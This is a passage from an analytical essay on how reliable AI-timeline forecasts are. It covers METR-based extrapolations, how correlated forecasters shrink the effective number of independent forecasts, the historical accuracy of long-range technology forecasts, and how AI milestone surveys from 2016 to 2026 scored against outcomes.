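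dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it fitted a one-off jump, from Anthropic's larger Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. METR had argued against there being only a jump, but a jump plus a smaller acceleration is harder to rule out. It would also make the forecasts later, because nobody should extrapolate a jump.

Another problem is that the February 2027 date comes from a model that had just been badly wrong. The date relies on the fewer than one in 25 runs that happened to be fast enough to match the new estimate. The authors looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. They asked for corrections, but thought it very unlikely that any modeling errors would undermine their main conclusions.

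The group's own record doesn't firmly support 2027 either. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. Yet in November they put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. The findings are compatible, because the grading covered many kinds of prediction and the November figure covered only one, but either finding alone would mislead a reader.

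### How many forecasts are there really?

The six methods in the table agree fairly well, and so do many forecasts by different people. How much that agreement is worth depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose *n* forecasters' errors all have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

(σ² ÷ *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

which is what one would get from *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. With 100 people and *r* = 0.5, that comes to 100 ÷ 50.5, or about two. More people hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*. Even at *r* = 0.1, the 1,714 researchers who answered the HLMI question in 2023 would count as ten.

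Nobody can measure *r* for a machine that doesn't exist yet, but we can trace the sources forecasters use, and very often they use METR. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called METR's time-horizon test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", and an engineer at Google DeepMind described it as many people's introduction to the idea that AI will be a big deal. It is also Todd's favorite benchmark. METR's *Notes* include a forecast by Thomas Kwa that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032, but this isn't an independent check on the AI Futures Project, because Kwa built it from the group's model. Several of the six methods above use either Anthropic's data or METR's study of Anthropic.

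Using different benchmarks doesn't solve this problem. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested which curves best predicted data not used to fit them, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability. Four measures are better than one, but most benchmarks favor tasks that a computer can mark. If AI is improving unusually fast at those tasks, all the measures will speed up together.

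It makes sense for forecasters to use METR's measurements if they are the best available. But ten forecasts that rest on them will be right or wrong together, so the tenth adds very little evidence to the first nine.

There is less evidence that forecasters defer to each other's dates than that they share data. Holden Karnofsky's 2021 forecast of 2060 openly drew on Cotra's model and on surveys of AI researchers, but most forecasters don't list their influences. In a laboratory experiment reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions and let some of them see other people's answers before answering again. Those students' estimates moved closer together without the group becoming more accurate, and the students grew more confident. AI forecasters see each other's dates all the time and may respond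 in the same way, but no one seems to have tested this by showing randomly chosen forecasters different dates and comparing their next forecasts.

### 2030 or 2040

On November 13, 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

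Two weeks later the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). He put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Part of the ten-year difference comes from definitions, because full automation includes far more than expert thinking. Someone could agree with Patel about experts in 2030 and still expect plumbing to take another decade. Erdil's 20% is well above zero, but someone who shared Patel's expectations would surely put it higher.

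What divides the two camps is largely how much faster research goes when AI does more of it. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as ideas, and AI can multiply the ideas more easily than the chips. A simple way to express this is

speed of progress = *L*^*a* × *C*^(1 − *a*),

where *L* is research labor, *C* is computing power for experiments, and *a* is how much labor matters. If AI makes *L* a hundred times larger while *C* stays the same, progress speeds up tenfold at *a* = 0.5 but only 2.5-fold at *a* = 0.2. Erdil has long leaned towards the lower end. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that the need for experiments would hold back research even if AI did the thinking. Lifland and colleagues lean the other way, and point out that speeding up overall progress 1.7 times is a much bigger achievement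 than making staff 1.7 times as productive. With *a* at 0.5 it would take about 2.9 times the labor.

They also disagree about whether AI's progress in mathematics is a good guide to its progress in other fields. A computer can check a proof, so an AI can try millions of approaches and learn from the ones that work. Much of AI research can be checked in a similar way, by measuring whether a change makes a model better at predicting text, and Patel's argument looks strong there. It is weaker for choosing which research direction to pursue, where models still fell short in METR's newest tests. It is weaker still for medicine or management, where it can take years to find out whether a decision was right. Tadepalli's objection to 2027 dates, that AI may have to wait for data from other fields, applies here.

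Some of this disagreement should become easier to judge during 2027. If AI labor inside the companies keeps multiplying but progress stays at about 1.7 times its old pace, experiments are probably the bottleneck, and dates nearer Erdil's will look more plausible. If the speed-up keeps growing, and time horizons for ordinary work inside the companies start to grow as fast as METR's, the early dates will be much better supported.

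## The record of long-range technology forecasts

Forecasts that superhuman AI will arrive in 2030 or 2040 can't be checked for years. But forecasters in the 1960s and 1970s made many predictions about the year 2000, and several researchers have since checked them. The share they judged correct ranges from 14% to 76%, partly because some forecasters had an easier task than others and partly because the researchers used very different scoring rules.

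### Did it exist by the date?

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade these forecasts on a scale from 1 ("Bingo") through 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?") (scale described in Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). About 45 of the 100 had an average grade of 2 or better, which counted as a pass.

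About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication passed, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. The judges gave good grades to the predictions of cheap worldwide communication and pervasive business use of computers, and their worst grades to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright thinks computing was easier to forecast because people could already see in 1967 that computers were steadily getting more powerful and cheaper.

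*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports much greater accuracy for military forecasts. Kott and Perconti took 81 predictions about ground warfare, nearly all for 2020, from 1990s writing that included a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, giving partial credit for near misses. A technology counted if someone had built and tested a complete system, even if no army used it. The average score was 0.76. Technologies for sensing, cyberwarfare and command averaged 0.87, while guns, armor, vehicles and other physical technologies averaged 0.65.

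That 0.76 doesn't describe any one forecaster's record. The list contains contradictions, such as one prediction that aircraft would carry electromagnetic guns and another that there would be none on the ground or in the air. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "X may be possible by 2020 if the research succeeds" became "X will be available by 2020". The judges finished their work two years before 2020, so they may have given some technologies too little credit, or credited others they expected to see soon.

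A bigger problem is that nobody counted the technologies that appeared but weren't on the list. Kott and Perconti consider such a miss as serious as a false prediction, because an army can lose a war to a weapon it didn't expect. A forecaster who names only things that laboratories are already working on can score well and still miss the technologies that matter most.

Kott and Perconti summarize the smallest study, Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011). In 1981 a Delphi panel predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen within thirty years and the other nine wouldn't. Thirteen of the predictions (72%) were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the panel probably had some skill, but 18 predictions in one field are weak evidence.

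### Did it arrive on time?

These three studies tested whether something existed or had happened by a certain date. A forecast of an arrival date should face a stricter test, because "2060" is a bad forecast for a machine that arrives in 2030, even if the machine still exists in 2060.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) started with 300 forecasts analysed for the US Defense Department. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. According to Kott and Perconti, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones.

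The grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) then paid for a follow-up study of longer-range forecasts, including some about population, energy and the economy. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, collected 761 usable forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, and could check 435 of them. By the same 30% rule, 35% succeeded. The success rate hardly changed with the forecast's range: 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that.

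The rule allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine on a thirty-year one, so those equal rates don't mean that distant events are as easy to date as near ones. We don't really know how fast accuracy falls with distance, because the earlier study used the same rule and found a steep drop.

| Forecasts | Number scored | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovations by 2000, from 1967 | 100 | Judges graded it "Okay" or better on average | about 45% |
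| Military technology for 2020, from the 1990s | 81 | A tested system, a product on sale or trial use | 76% (average score) |
| Mental health care by 2011, from 1981 | 18 | The development happened, or didn't, as predicted | 72% |
| Technology more than ten years ahead | part of about 300 | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | 14% |
| Several fields, ten or more years ahead | 435 | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | 35% |

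The two lowest figures are the most relevant to AI because they count a forecast as successful only if its date was roughly right. But the 30% rule can give odd results. In 1972 someone predicted that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was only about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005. The rule would still count the forecast as a success, because it allows an error of eight years on a 28-year forecast.

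Mullins also compared forecasting methods. Extending numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, computer models 38%, scenarios 30% and asking experts 16%. But all but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single study, which the RAND Corporation published in 1964. The low score for experts may show only that RAND's experts did unusually badly, or that they tackled harder questions.

Mullins's claim that every method beat guessing is also wrong, or at least unsupported. A guesser would succeed 21% of the time, while experts, excluding a few extreme cases, succeeded 17% of the time. The gap was small enough to be luck, which Mullins took as evidence that the experts were better than the guesser, but it shows only that they might not have been worse.

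### Whether and when

Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting *whether* something will happen, while quantitative methods are best for predicting *when*. If so, we should trust AI researchers who say that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will come, but estimate the date by extrapolating a trend.

The follow-up study is evidence against the first half of that advice. Mullins found that the predicted event had happened for only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts used in the statistical tests, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts from numerical trends. When the events did happen, the expert forecasts had missed the date by ten years on average and the trend forecasts by a little over five. The experts in this sample were therefore worse at predicting both whether something would happen and when, though the sample again comes largely from the same RAND study.

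Across all methods, 236 of the 423 events in those tests (56%) had happened by the time of the study, but only 152 (36%) had happened on time. Forecasters were therefore right more often about whether an event would happen than about when. This isn't much of an achievement, because every event that happens on time also counts as having happened, and late events raise the total as the years pass.

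Both studies also found that forecasts were about as likely to be too late as too early. This finding covers only events that have happened, because the error in years cannot be calculated for the other 187. Most of the forecasts for those events presumably gave a date that was too early. The RAND experts are an extreme case. They look like pessimists because the events that did happen came, on average, six years earlier than they had predicted, but two-thirds of their events had not happened.

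### Forecasts with probabilities

These results show how accurate the forecasters were, but we can't measure their calibration without knowing how sure they were, and most of them gave no probabilities. The military writers were well calibrated on average if they were about 76% sure of each prediction, but badly overconfident if they were certain.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that one could find a responsible opinion giving each of their 100 innovations "a great likelihood", and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. They also listed 25 less likely innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That means odds from 1:5 to 5:1, or probabilities from 17% to 83%, so they must have thought the main 100 were more than 83% likely. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, since about 45% of the 100 came true. Even if "a great likelihood"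 meant something like 65–90%, their estimates were still much too high.

With 100 forecasts, such a large gap is hard to blame on bad luck. Most forecasters leave far fewer. Suppose someone always says 80% and turns out to be right 60% of the time. After *n* independent forecasts, the standard error of that 60% is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ *n*), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. To rule out 80%, we need

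1.96 × √(0.24 ÷ *n*) < 0.2,

which means *n* must be more than 23, so it takes about 24 forecasts. Ten aren't enough, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 80% will get six or fewer out of ten right about 12% of the time.

Even 24 forecasts are often too few. A forecaster whose true success rate is 60% will score above 60% in about half of all samples of that size, and so go undetected. An 80% chance of detection requires about 36 forecasts. If the true rate is 75%, nearly 300 are needed just for the confidence interval to exclude 80%. Someone who makes two twenty-year forecasts a year will wait 31 years for the first 24 results. The forecasts must also be independent, which they are not if they all depend on computers getting cheaper.

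The best long-range evidence with probabilities comes from politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The last answers came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored them with the Brier score,

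(*f* − *x*)²,

where *f* is the probability given and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. These were the average scores for the 25-year forecasts:

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Giving every case the true average rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |

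The last row is a demanding baseline because it uses the true rate, which nobody could have known in 1997. The nuclear specialists' error was half as large. On average they gave a 72% chance to the countries that did declare themselves nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. Both groups of forecasters were about equally well calibrated, so nearly all of the specialists' advantage came from better discrimination between the two kinds of country. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023) reports that they were ahead whatever probability one requires before acting on a forecast. But specialists in border disputes did no better than anyone else.

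So some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues claim little more than that, because they picked slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. All the nuclear successes also involve just three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, however many people made forecasts about them. The forecasters spent only about a minute on each country, which makes the result more impressive. 65% of their answers were zero, partly because the scale had nothing between 0 and 10%.

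The study also tested whether people's answers for different periods were consistent. A steady risk of 10% every five years adds up to 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% over 25 years. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their later answers too little. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 don't seem to have made this mistake. Their median chance of HLMI was 10% within ten years and 50% within forty, while a steady rate would give 34% within forty. Their higher figure is reasonable if they expected progress to build on itself.

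Experts also give probability ranges for the future cost of solar power and other energy technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites a 2021 comparison by Meng and colleagues in which simple models forecast energy costs better than experts did. Experts did especially badly on young technologies. The models used experience curves, which assume that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever built doubles. If that percentage is 20%, ten doublings cut the cost to 0.8¹⁰, or 11% of its starting level.

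Forecasts of clean technology costs have usually been too pessimistic. According to *Clean technology cost projections*, many projections for solar panels and batteries are still too high. But experts don't always underestimate progress. Kahn and Wiener overestimated it, and solar panels and batteries may not be typical, since they are famous partly because they kept getting cheaper.

### Why the record teaches so little

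In a 2019 essay for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser tried to learn from the record of past long-range forecasts how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from that record.

Many of the old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that automation would progress by 2000 from "menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a program that does well on IQ tests, or one that plays chess, would count. Another from that year was that there would be a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could be true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. Mullins found a forecast that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984. The bazooka had appeared in 1942, so the researchers assumed they must be misreading the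 forecast.

Even precise forecasts can be impossible to check. One said that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the sources Mullins's team found had no figures for that year. Others concerned Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union, which no longer exist. The team could not check 43% of the forecasts it had considered usable. If the clearest forecasts were also the easiest to get right, the 35% success rate overstates how accurate the forecasts were as a whole.

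Forecasts without probabilities cause a different problem, because words convey likelihood poorly. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when a colleague asked what that meant, he said 10%. His team produced a chain reaction in December 1942. Most people would take "remote possibility" to mean far less than 10% and would think Fermi had blundered, but a single outcome is almost no evidence of how well calibrated he was.

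Even a high score means little without a baseline, because anyone can be right every time by making easy predictions, such as that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. To judge how hard a set of forecasts was, we would need to know what ordinary educated people would have predicted at the time, or what a straight line through past data would have given. Hardly any of the old studies recorded either. Muehlhauser also found the random-guess baselines in both the Defense Department study and its follow-up unconvincing. The follow-up's baseline treats an event as equally likely in any year of a 59-year span, which makes no sense for something like population growth.

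The forecasters also had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the organizers of even the best-known exercises never checked the results. Few exercises had people compete on the same questions, so it is hard to tell which methods worked. The follow-up Open Philanthropy paid for had so many of these problems that he advised against drawing any major conclusions from it.

Tetlock's work avoids most of these faults, but until the 25-year results came out, it covered much shorter periods. In his later tournament, which produced the first superforecasters, most questions closed within six months. Muehlhauser cites an unpublished report on the tournament in which superforecasters were roughly as accurate about 375 days before a question closed as they were 125 days before, while ordinary forecasters were close to chance at 375 days. This is encouraging for superforecasters'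 forecasts about a year ahead, but it doesn't show how accurate their forecasts for 2047 will be.

### The argument over futurists

The record of people who predict the future for a living is also disputed. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky had the consultancy Arb Research score old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky thought Asimov had done well and Heinlein badly, and that the overall record was good enough that nobody should dismiss forecasts about AI just because they are long-range.

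The programmer and blogger Dan Luu disagreed. To avoid choosing convenient examples, Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and looked for predictions old enough to judge. Every futurist Luu could score had a poor record. Luu put Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku's at 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon's at 10%. Several others had been too vague to score or had made too few predictions whose dates had passed. Luu took this as evidence against relying on today's predictions about the distant future.

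The two sides scored different people, so they could both be right about the people they chose. Luu's way of choosing was better, at least for the futurists. But Luu picked the successful forecasters used for comparison from memory, which Luu admits could bias the results. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, scored 100%, largely by betting against other people's wild predictions. Caplan may well have excellent judgement, but it is usually easier to predict that something won't happen than that it will. The gap between Caplan's score and Kurzweil's 7% therefore reflects the difficulty of their predictions as well as their skill.

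Luu's explanation of why futurists fail is more useful than the scores. The worst forecasters applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential progress, to every subject and rarely examined their mistakes, while the better ones knew a field deeply and learned from their errors.

I think this is consistent with the good results for trends in the other studies, because extending a trend in a measured quantity is different from predicting how the trend will change the world. A forecaster can be right that computers will be a thousand times cheaper and wrong about nearly everything people will do with them. The dates in the previous section depend on both steps, and futurists have usually gone wrong on the second.

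### A machine with no precedent

Forecasts about computing did better than others in three of these studies. Albright found this for forecasts about handling information, as did Kott and Perconti. Fye and colleagues found it for computers and for autonomous or robotic technologies, though their data didn't explain why. These results don't necessarily mean that dates for superhuman AI deserve more trust than dates for, say, fusion power.

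This argument has some merit. Moravec and Kurzweil dated cheap, brain-scale computing fairly well, as we should expect if Albright is right about steady trends. But the 1967 computing forecasts that proved correct were mostly about wider use of machines that already existed. HLMI doesn't exist yet, so in that respect it is closer to human hibernation, which also depended on somebody finding a way to do it. The comparison may be unfair to AI in one way, because progress towards HLMI is now rapid and measurable, and there was no similar progress towards hibernation.

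Forecasts for newer energy technologies can depend heavily on the choice of model when there is little data. *The structure of technological learning* examined equipment that splits water to make hydrogen. Several reasonable models gave very different future costs, even with the same learning rate, because they differed on whether experience with one design or in one country helps with others. AI forecasters have a similar problem when they decide how far progress in mathematics or coding carries over to other work.

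Asking experts different questions may help. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts how complex each part of a technology was and how much it had to be customized, rather than what it would cost in the future. They then used past data on similar technologies to turn the answers into cost forecasts. When they tested this method on solar and wind power, the projected ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83–100%. The equivalent for AI would be to ask researchers what current systems can't do and why, then use a model to estimate the date, but there are no earlier superhuman machines to provide the data for such a model.

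The people who know most about a technology may be too optimistic about it. *Past speculations of the future* (Doos, Packer and colleagues, 2016) cites an analysis of German and Austrian technology forecasts from the 1990s, in which the experts who rated their own knowledge highest tended to be more optimistic than those slightly less expert. AGI researchers are similarly more optimistic than other AI researchers, although the experts who know most could also be right.

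Tetlock's forecasters answered one question about an event without a close precedent, the use of a nuclear weapon in combat. The 1945 bombings weren't a close precedent because no other country could retaliate at the time. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave this an average chance of 11% within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. It didn't happen, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if it had happened before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. For the next hundred years the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%, so knowing who had the better record doesn't help us choose between them.

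## Scored forecasts about AI

Nobody can yet score a forecast of superhuman AI. But since 2016 forecasters have also put dates and probabilities on smaller steps towards it, such as winning at poker or writing a good school essay, and many of those dates have passed.

### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war, and the organizers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to four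 AI results that happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The first three rows are hard to interpret on their own, because someone who spreads probability over many possible scores can give each one only a little. It matters more that AI scored higher than expected on all three tests. The olympiad question is easier to interpret. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which both groups had thought very unlikely.

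The specialists gave each result between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. All four results came from the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. If they were unrelated, we could multiply the probabilities, and the specialists' combined probability would be about 65 times the superforecasters'. The participants expected far more progress on clean hydrogen and carbon capture than there was, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

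Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters didn't beat two very simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. Group medians were much more accurate than individual forecasts and may have beaten the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule. The comparison somewhat favors the simple rules, because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and it doesn't show that extending a trend would have predicted the olympiad result.

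When the organizers sorted participants into four groups by short-range accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100, the correlations were all close to zero. Short-range accuracy therefore didn't show whose long-range views to trust, which the organizers had hoped it would. Most of the 38 questions weren't about AI, so this test provides little evidence about people who are good at forecasting AI in particular. The specialists, who were less surprised by the AI results, also gave an earlier date for advanced AI, 2046 against 2060 (*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Only nine of them answered that question.

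The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and specialists gave 9%.

### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest survey attracted a very different crowd. Half of its respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what had happened by the end of 2025:

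| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
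| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole, with two almost exactly right, two too low and one too high. The FrontierMath median of 40% was accurate partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 model raised the record from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before that were well below the final score and later ones were somewhat above it, so the errors offset each other in the overall median.

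Among the benchmarks, respondents' forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, which tests hacking. Some respondents thought that AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, which would make their products look dangerous. Respondents made a similar mistake about biological and chemical weapons, giving only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of that risk from medium to high, which it did.

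The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey started from an outdated figure. It used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by the end of that year combined revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore accounts for about 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from revenue growing 4.8-fold in a year, faster than even these enthusiasts expected.

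Some respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure contained the answer. Across all seven questions, about 77% of the ranges did, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters, but the figure was 87% for SWE-bench Verified and only 58% for revenue. Because everyone was forecasting the same seven outcomes, one more surprise like revenue would have made the group look overconfident.

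### The milestones of 2016

AI Impacts' 2016 survey asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do 32 specific tasks, and their forecasts have to be scored against the exact wording of the questions. The pooled forecast for Go was 2034, though DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol two months before the survey. That win didn't settle the question because, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the question allowed the machine to train only on as many games as the best human players have played. Lee had played perhaps 50,000 games, and AlphaGo about a hundred million.

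A task counted as feasible once a leading lab could do it within a year "if they chose to". This makes failures hard to score, because a lab may not have tried. The first careful grading, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* (2023), by a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, therefore counted only what someone had publicly achieved by February 2023. AI had done ten of the tasks, and the surveyed researchers' forecasts implied about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, against 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Multiplying the time to each forecast date by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing it by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.29. Shuffling the dates among the tasks gave 0.31, so the surveyed researchers also had some idea of which tasks would come first.

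These scores depend on debatable judgements. The Rethink Priorities post counted the school essay as not yet done, because teachers had given ChatGPT's essays poor marks. Changing that one answer raises the researchers' score to 0.24. The post also counted beating professional testers at all Atari games as not done, although *Atari early* had treated it as reached ahead of schedule.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), graded the same list and found the forecasts about as likely to be too early as too late. The table below takes its forecasts from the survey's pooled dates and its outcomes up to 2023 from Alexander.

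| Task | Pooled date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2019 | Not done by June 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not done by June 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 2022 | Not done by June 2023 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2022 |
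| Write a history essay that earns high grades at school | 2026 | 2023 |
| Explain a program's moves in any game it plays well | 2026 | 2022 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Feasible by 2026 at the latest |

The Putnam entry follows from the definition of "feasible", because a lab whose AI can solve famous research problems, as described below, could surely prepare an AI for a student competition.

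Six of the 32 tasks had pooled dates before Alexander's grading. AI had done two of them, poker and sorting long lists of numbers, but not the other four, which were three kinds of video game and the laundry. It had also done nine tasks that weren't due yet, seven of which involved language or code. So the researchers did well on average because their excessive optimism about some kinds of task offset their excessive pessimism about others.

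Whether the researchers' accuracy was "mind-boggling", as Alexander called it, also depends on which of their answers are scored. Those who named a year for a 50% chance gave a median of 2023 for the school essay, which was exactly right. The survey's published date, which also includes the people who estimated probabilities, was 2026.

### A survey that missed the present

When AI Impacts repeated the questions in summer 2022, the forecasts were much less accurate. By Alexander's count, AI had done nine of the tasks earlier than forecast and none later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had happened before the survey. An AI called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this in 2027.

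Respondents may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about things AI could already do. Alexander checked this with five tasks that ChatGPT managed about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had put these between four and ten years away, so that assumption can't be the whole explanation. They may also have applied stricter standards than the judges. Some tasks require AI to be "better than an expert" or to give "good" answers, which leaves a lot to judgement.

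Alexander suspects that the researchers were choosing a number of years that sounded right. Over the six years between surveys, the median task date moved back three years, halfway between the zero expected if they always named the same year and the six expected if they always named the same distance. A habit of saying "about five years" for moderately hard problems would have looked accurate in 2016, when many of them really were five or six years off, but not in 2022, when they were months away. If he is right, the 2016 researchers' good score is weaker evidence of skill than it seems.

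### Two famous problems

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues added some harder tasks. One was to take a list of long-unsolved mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, and "solve one without more input from humans". Their chart places the even-odds date for this task after the one for HLMI, which was 2047. One person could not consistently hold both forecasts, because HLMI has to be able to do every task, including this one. Different people answered the two questions, but the later date shows how far off respondents thought the mathematics was.

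Less than three years later, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

The words "without more input from humans" leave some room for argument about Navier–Stokes. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies this. The dispute hardly matters for the question LEAP put to its experts, which also counted substantial help from AI. Murphy and colleagues reported in 2025 that the experts gave it a 60% chance by 2040.

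Someone who gives 60% to an event that happens hasn't made a mistake. The surprise is how soon it happened. If the 60% is spread evenly over the fifteen years to 2040, the chance in any one year is

1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 6%,

and anyone who expected AI to keep improving would have put less than that on the first year. The median expert therefore probably gave an AI solution by autumn 2026 a chance of about one in twenty, and the quarter of experts who said less than 30% by 2040 gave it about one in fifty.

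LEAP's experts also expected AI to score 75% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by 2030. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised fourth tier, the hardest. Such a model would very likely score above 75% on the three easier tiers, though its fourth-tier score doesn't prove that.

In April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists to forecast the longest 80% time horizon, as measured by METR, that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. Experts forecast 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already above the public's forecast and close to the other two.

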